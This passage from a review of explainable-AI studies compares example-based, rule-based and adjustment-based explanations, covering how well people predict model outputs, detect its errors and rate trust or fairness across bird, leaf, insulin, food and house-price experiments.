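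Two smaller experiments also found that contrast helped people judge a system's output, although their results aren't specifically about example-based explanations. Gentile's *Publications*, an annotated list of the researcher's own work, describes a test in which 24 people used a machine-learning aid to maintain a hydraulic system. Normative explanations reduced the time people took and the workload they reported. Adding contrastive explanations also helped people tell the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a ten-person study in which evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved diagnostic accuracy compared with a single prediction.

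### Predicting the label from five neighbours

In a forward simulation test, neighbours from a single class give away the answer. Experimenters can avoid this by showing neighbours from five classes, with the photographs shuffled and the probabilities hidden. A participant could then look at the new bird beside five labelled ones and say which label the model would give.

Another result from Nguyen, Chen and colleagues suggests a limit on how well the obvious strategy, choosing the bird that looks most similar, could work. They reordered a classifier's ten most probable labels by the similarity of the closest photograph from each class, measured in the classifier's own representation. Accuracy fell from 85.83% to 60.20%, so the top label must have changed on at least 25.6% of the photographs. Even a person who used the same measure of similarity and always chose the closest bird would match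 the classifier's output at most 74.4% of the time.

This display better suits the study's main system, which produced the labels that participants judged. The system adds a second network, the comparator, which takes the new photograph and one neighbour as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether they show the same species. The system multiplies this score by the classifier's confidence in the neighbour's species and outputs the label with the highest product.

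Suppose the classifier gives "Caspian tern" a confidence of 0.5 and "elegant tern" 0.4. The comparator gives the closest Caspian tern 0.3 and the closest elegant tern 0.9. Multiplying the two scores for each species gives 0.15 and 0.36, so the system outputs "elegant tern". A person who sees both neighbours can try to judge them as the comparator does, but can't see the classifier's confidence.

That missing information may not matter much. Accuracy was 87.72% with the comparator's scores alone and 88.59% with the products, so the two versions must have agreed on the correct label for at least 76.3% of the photographs. A person who judged resemblance as the comparator does would therefore match the full system more often than the closest-bird strategy could match the original classifier. However, these calculations use ten classes, while participants saw only five, and nobody has measured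 how closely people's judgements of birds agree with the comparator's.

### The same leaves in three layouts

The arrangement of examples can also affect how people interpret them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested this with a classifier that sorted leaves into ten plant species. The classifier was 71% accurate and used 14 measurements of each leaf, such as elongation.

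Their method for choosing examples, Escape Routes, links each leaf to its nearest neighbours, typically eight, to make a network of similar leaves. It then finds the shortest routes outwards from the new leaf and follows each one until it reaches a leaf of a different species. The program then removes side branches that don't lead to another species. The remaining leaves range from close matches of the predicted species to the first examples of other species along each route.

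Yang, Huang and colleagues call the leaves of the predicted species normative and the leaves at the ends of the routes comparative. They use "normative" differently from Cai and colleagues, because the algorithm doesn't look for typical leaves or know the true species. In the lighthouse example, this method would show a series of candles leading towards a lighthouse, not a set of typical lighthouses.

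The researchers tested three layouts of the same leaves. A grid had one column for each species, a tree showed the routes, and a graph added further links between neighbours. The leaves appeared either as greyscale photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of the measurements. Each version also had a control condition with no examples.

The 33 participants worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, and each completed all eight conditions. On each trial, they saw a leaf and the classifier's label, decided whether to follow the label, and then learned whether it was correct. The main measure, which Yang, Huang and colleagues call appropriate trust, is the share of trials on which people followed a correct label or rejected an incorrect one, so it is a form of error detection. In every condition, 20 of the 27 main trials had a correct label, so a person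 who always followed the classifier would have scored 74%.

Every display was better than no examples. With photographs, people made the right decision almost every time and scored very similarly with all three layouts, although they found the grid most helpful. When the examples were rose charts, people made better decisions with trees and graphs than with grids. Layout seems to matter more when the examples are hard to read.

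Photographs led to far better decisions than rose charts, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. But the rose charts showed the measurements that the classifier used, while the photographs also contained details it never received. People can use those details to work out the species themselves and reject a label that doesn't fit. If they had to predict the classifier's label instead, the extra details might mislead them.

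All three layouts contained the same mixture of species, so the experiment can't show whether a display should include one class or several. Because participants received feedback after every trial, they may also have learned which kinds of leaf the classifier often got wrong. A forward test on leaves without labels would have measured that knowledge directly.

### An experiment that could settle the question

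Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment is already a forward test of a comparative display, but it had no group that saw typical photographs instead.

A direct comparison could follow the order of Hase and Bansal's forward test, in which participants see explained cases first and then make predictions on new ones. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes experiments that used this order for other kinds of explanation.

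A QuickDraw version could work in the same way. Everyone would study the same sketches with the network's outputs, and each of five groups would see different training drawings beside them:

- no additional drawings
- randomly chosen drawings
- typical drawings of the intended object
- the closest drawings from any class
- half typical and half closest

Apart from the group with none, every group would see the same number of drawings, each marked with the network's output.

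In the test, people would see new sketches on their own and choose between two outputs, the object the artist intended and its strongest rival. To balance the test, the researchers would choose the sketches so that the network had recognised exactly half of them. Some sketches would lie near the border between the two classes and others far from it, because the lighthouse example suggests that the displays may differ mainly near the border. In a second test, people would see the studied sketches again with a few lines added or removed and predict whether the output changed.

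The researchers should report scores separately for the sketches the network classified correctly and the ones it got wrong, because typical drawings might only teach people what a lighthouse looks like and so reinforce belief projection. Improvement on both kinds would be much better evidence that people had learned something about the network.

If individual scores typically vary by about 10 points around their group's average, such an experiment would need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The five groups would need about 315 people in total, just over a quarter of the number in the original QuickDraw study. Testing whether the better display changes with distance from the border would take more people. Participants could also rate how well they understood the network and how capable it seemed, which would show whether the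 displays that raise these ratings also help people predict the network's output.

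## Examples compared with rules and with listed adjustments

A designer can also state the model's reason instead of showing examples. A bank could show a rejected applicant three similar applicants, or it could tell them that it rejects anyone who earns less than $30,000 a year. The rule seems more useful for predicting the bank's next decision, because it gives the relevant feature and the cutoff, which the applicant would have to infer from the three cases. Two groups of researchers compared these approaches by asking people to predict a system's output, and others compared them on ratings and decisions.

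### Insulin advice explained by rules or by past days

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to control their blood sugar, and the right dose depends on factors such as exercise, sleep and stress. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, invented a system that used six fixed rules to advise a patient to take a higher or lower dose than usual. For example, it advised a lower dose if the patient planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, and a higher one if the temperature was above 26°C. Some situations also mentioned factors that had no effect on the advice, such as mood.

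Forty-five healthy people imagined themselves as patients, 15 in each of three groups. One group saw only the advice, and another saw the advice and the rule behind it. The example group saw the advice and two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the opposite advice had proved correct.

All participants studied 18 situations, each described by three factors. They then read 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each one, they predicted the system's advice and chose the factor they thought had determined it. The prediction question tests forward simulation, and participants couldn't get the answer from an explanation because none was shown at this stage.

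People who had seen rules named the deciding factor more often than either other group (p < .001). People who had seen examples did no better at this than people who had seen only the advice (p = .796). The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264). The paper prints the same test statistic, 14.816, for the group differences in naming the deciding factor and in predicting the advice, which must be a slip. That value would give a p-value far below .001, while a p-value of .264 corresponds to a statistic of about 1.4. Van der Waa and colleagues' conclusions match the p-value of .264.

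The experiment could have missed a real benefit, since groups of 15 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. The task may also have been too easy. People without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The system's advice was always correct, so anyone who reasoned sensibly about exercise and insulin would often have predicted it without learning anything about the system.

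The rules may have helped less than expected because an exact threshold matters only near the border. If a patient plans an hour of exercise, someone who knows that exercise lowers the dose will predict the advice correctly without knowing the 17-minute limit. The limit helps with a patient who plans 15 or 19 minutes. Past cases help even less there because they show only a range in which the border lies. Van der Waa and colleagues note that people need time to infer a border from examples, so a longer learning phase might have changed the example group's results. Several participants also said they found both kinds of explanation hard to apply to new situations.

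People who saw rules rated their own understanding higher than people who saw only the advice (p = .001), although they predicted no better. Across all participants, the correlation between this rating and how well people predicted was −0.007. In Hase and Bansal's study, ratings of explanations also did not indicate who would predict correctly.

A second experiment, with 45 other people, measured decision accuracy. The system was now wrong a third of the time because three of its thresholds were too high. For example, it recommended a lower dose only for more than 20 minutes of exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. Participants practised with feedback, then chose doses with the advice and explanation in view. Those who saw examples followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation (p < .001), and so did those who saw rules (p = .049). Neither group made significantly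 more correct decisions (p = .192). The advice was wrong only when a value fell between the correct threshold and the system's, as with 18 minutes of exercise. An example of a similar day when the same advice was right would give a person no reason to suspect that it was wrong today.

### Predicting an AI's answer and giving one's own

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports separate experiments on prediction and on decisions that used nearly the same materials. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each plate's nutrients. The AI was wrong on six plates. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of food that the AI had classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients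 that the AI had recognised.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people learned each plate's true fat content and then predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer with its explanation and then gave their own answer.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted the AI's answer, plates with AI errors | 40% | 41% |
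| Preferred this AI after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI after deciding | 37% | 63% |

Examples and ingredient lists were equally useful for predicting the AI's answers, but examples helped people much more when they had to overrule a wrong answer (p = .01). One wrong answer came with photographs of sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, although the plate held churros with chocolate, so the mistake was easy to see. People preferred and trusted the AI that showed examples after the prediction task, but preferred and trusted the one that listed ingredients after the decision task, even though it had led them to accept more mistakes.

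Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tasks can mislead researchers about how well an AI will support decisions. They argue that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can make a decision while barely reading it. They suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort, so people followed the AI instead of making that effort. They repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

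The experiments also differed in that the decision displays included the AI's answer, while the prediction task revealed the true answer. Still, the results are a good reason not to use either score as a substitute for the other.

The prediction scores were also low. Participants knew the true fat content, so always giving the true answer would have matched the AI on 18 of 24 plates, or 75%. The participants matched it on 64%. Based on the published figures, they expected a mistake on 40% of the plates where the AI made one and on about 28% of the others, so they were only slightly able to distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation helped.

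Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to make the food decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people had after the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have forced them to study each explanation. Many said examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's errors more often when it showed examples, sometimes because they thought the photographs looked similar enough.

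### High ratings for advice, low ratings for fairness

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation, using 286 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person answered 14 multiple-choice common-sense questions, such as which season would suit a hiker with allergies. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. The case-based group saw three short earlier scenarios with their answers. Other groups saw a sentence about the most relevant feature, a small decision tree, or a "counterfactual explanation", which stated how the scenario would have to change for the second most likely answer to become the most likely.

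Participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, for a total score between 30 and 210. Case-based explanations averaged 172, second only to counterfactual explanations at 177. The average was 158 with no explanation and 145 with a table of probabilities. Case-based explanations scored significantly higher than the probability table, but only counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation. The case-based group also gave the robot the highest average trust rating, although trust did not differ significantly between groups.

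The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how many questions people answered correctly or how often they followed the robot. The case-based group was one of only three groups that, on average, reported agreeing with the robot's wrong suggestions.

Some of the 30 statements concerned prediction, including one about whether the participant could have applied the robot's reasoning to new problems, but Silva and colleagues did not test this ability. They wrote all the explanations by hand, without an underlying model. They also told participants that a different robot answered each question, so participants had no single system whose answers they could learn to predict.

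Cases did worse when people judged whether a decision was fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, described automated decisions that went against someone, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. They explained each decision in one of four ways: with a similar past case, with the weight of each input, with the changes that would have altered the outcome, or with statistics about groups the person belonged to. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, quotes their finding that case-based explanations lowered people's sense that the decision was appropriate and the process fair. Ratings were consistently lower than for explanations that listed changes, but only sometimes lower than for the other two.

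The effect appeared mainly when people could compare several explanation styles. When they saw only one style, the scenario mattered more than the explanation. Binns and colleagues measured perceptions of justice and state that they weren't concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic.

### What a bare case leaves out

Dodge quotes an explanation that Binns and colleagues used for a car insurance price. It described a similar customer, Claire, who was 38, had driven for 18 years, covered 850 miles a month, sometimes broke the speed limit and made a quarter of her trips at night. She had one accident in the following year.

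Someone who reads this can't tell which parts of Claire's record counted against them. The insurer's model might use only the speeding, the mileage together with the night driving, or all five features. Five features can form 31 combinations, and Claire's case is consistent with all of them. The reader can't predict whether driving less at night would lower the price. An explanation that the price would drop if fewer than 10% of trips were at night would answer that question, but it wouldn't show how mileage affects the price.

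A second case narrows the choice only if it differs from the first in the right way. Suppose another customer, Omar, matches Claire on everything except night driving and gets a lower price. The model's price must depend on night driving, at least for drivers like these two. If Omar also drives less and never speeds, the lower price could come from any of the three differences or a mixture. Real records seldom contain pairs that differ in a single feature, so readers usually have to guess. They tend to rely on what looks similar to them, which may not be what the model measures.

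Dodge makes a related argument with a map of cases. An explanation can draw on the case in question, the training data and the border between the model's outputs. Similar cases show how the case relates to the training data but leave out the border. A neighbour at a given distance may get the same output as the case in one part of the map and a different output in another, and the reader doesn't know which part the case is in.

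Sometimes the cases suggest a different output from the model's. In an earlier study by Dodge and others, a model predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the explanation gave the share of people with identical features who had done so. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the outcome the model predicted, so a reader who went with the majority would have predicted the model's output wrongly. Participants in that study rated case-based explanations as the least fair of four kinds. One objected that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, barely half of whom had reoffended.

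Dodge concludes that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the model itself works by nearest neighbours or something similar. Prototype classifiers would arguably meet that condition. But the objection is too broad as a claim about prediction, because cases can indicate what a model is likely to predict without explaining why. In Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment, neighbours raised people's fidelity even though the model was a random forest, not a nearest-neighbour model.

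### House prices with itemised changes

Estate agents value a house by finding similar houses that sold recently, called comparables, and adjusting each sale price for the differences. They add money for a missing bathroom, for example, or subtract it for extra floor space. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang and colleagues use a model to calculate these adjustments, so each example comes with a list of the model's estimates of what each difference is worth.

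The simplest version uses LIME to fit a straight line near each comparable and extends it to the new house. This goes wrong if the model's prices don't follow a straight line. For example, a model might add $200 for each square foot up to 1,500 and $100 for each one above that. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 square feet, a line fitted at 1,000 would add $200,000, but the model would add $150,000.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version called trace adjustments, which follows the model in stages. The program creates a series of imaginary houses between the comparable and the new house, and fits a separate straight line to each stage. It chooses the stages that minimise a total penalty, which is mainly the gap between the fitted prices and the model's own. The rest of the penalty discourages changing many features at once, changing the same feature twice, reversing direction, and making some price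 steps much larger than others.

One of their displays values a 910-square-foot house. A comparable sold for $600,000, and the new house matches it except in three respects.

| Change to the comparable | Effect on price | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start from its sale price | | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $526,000 |
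| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,800 |

Another comparable house sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after adjustments. The program weights the two adjusted prices by each house's similarity to the new house, 46% and 54%, which gives 0.46 × $570,800 + 0.54 × $662,300, or about $620,200. Without adjustments, the same weights would give $659,400.

Each row compares two houses that differ in one feature, like the pairs Claire and Omar formed. A reader can see that this model's predictions depend heavily on distance to downtown, since moving the house about 90 yards closer adds $44,800. The sale prices alone would not show this.

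The model estimated this house at $504,600, so a reader who took the adjusted total of $620,200 as the model's estimate would be $115,600 too high. More than half of the gap exists because the adjustments start from real sale prices, and the model had valued both comparables below what they sold for. The remaining $51,400 or so exists because the listed changes don't fully reproduce the model's own. In automatic tests on house prices, trace adjustments came closer to the model's estimates than straight-line adjustments or unadjusted cases did, but the total for a single house can still be far off.

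### What the adjustments did for people

Zhang and colleagues tested the displays on 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries. Each person used one of four displays: comparables alone, comparables with a single line fitted through all of them, comparables with straight-line adjustments, or comparables with trace adjustments. For each item, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

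People shown trace adjustments made significantly smaller errors than those shown the other displays (p < .0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = .0008). People shown straight-line adjustments did about as well as those shown comparables alone, so an itemised list was not enough by itself. Errors fell when people saw two comparables instead of one and rose between three and four. People rated the displays about equally helpful and easy to use.

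These results measure decision accuracy, because the researchers scored each estimate against the real price or salary. Trace adjustments gave totals closer to the true values in the automatic tests, so a person could have improved by copying the adjusted total without understanding the model. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant did roughly this, checking that each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then accepting the total.

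In the same study, some participants who saw plain comparables relied on only the closest one or two houses. Others looked at the model's errors on the comparables, and one participant who saw that the model had undervalued all of them raised their own estimate above the model's. That participant had learned that the model's estimates tended to be low, and could have used this to predict its next output.

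Traces also had drawbacks. Several students found them overwhelming, and one stopped opening the detailed steps after a few practice cases. Five property professionals generally liked seeing one feature change at a time, which matched how they worked. One warned that the imaginary houses have no market price, so relying on them could make a valuation less certain. This matters less for predicting the model's output, because the model gives every imaginary house a price. Each step is in effect a counterfactual simulation question with its answer shown, so researchers could hide the last few answers and ask people to predict them.
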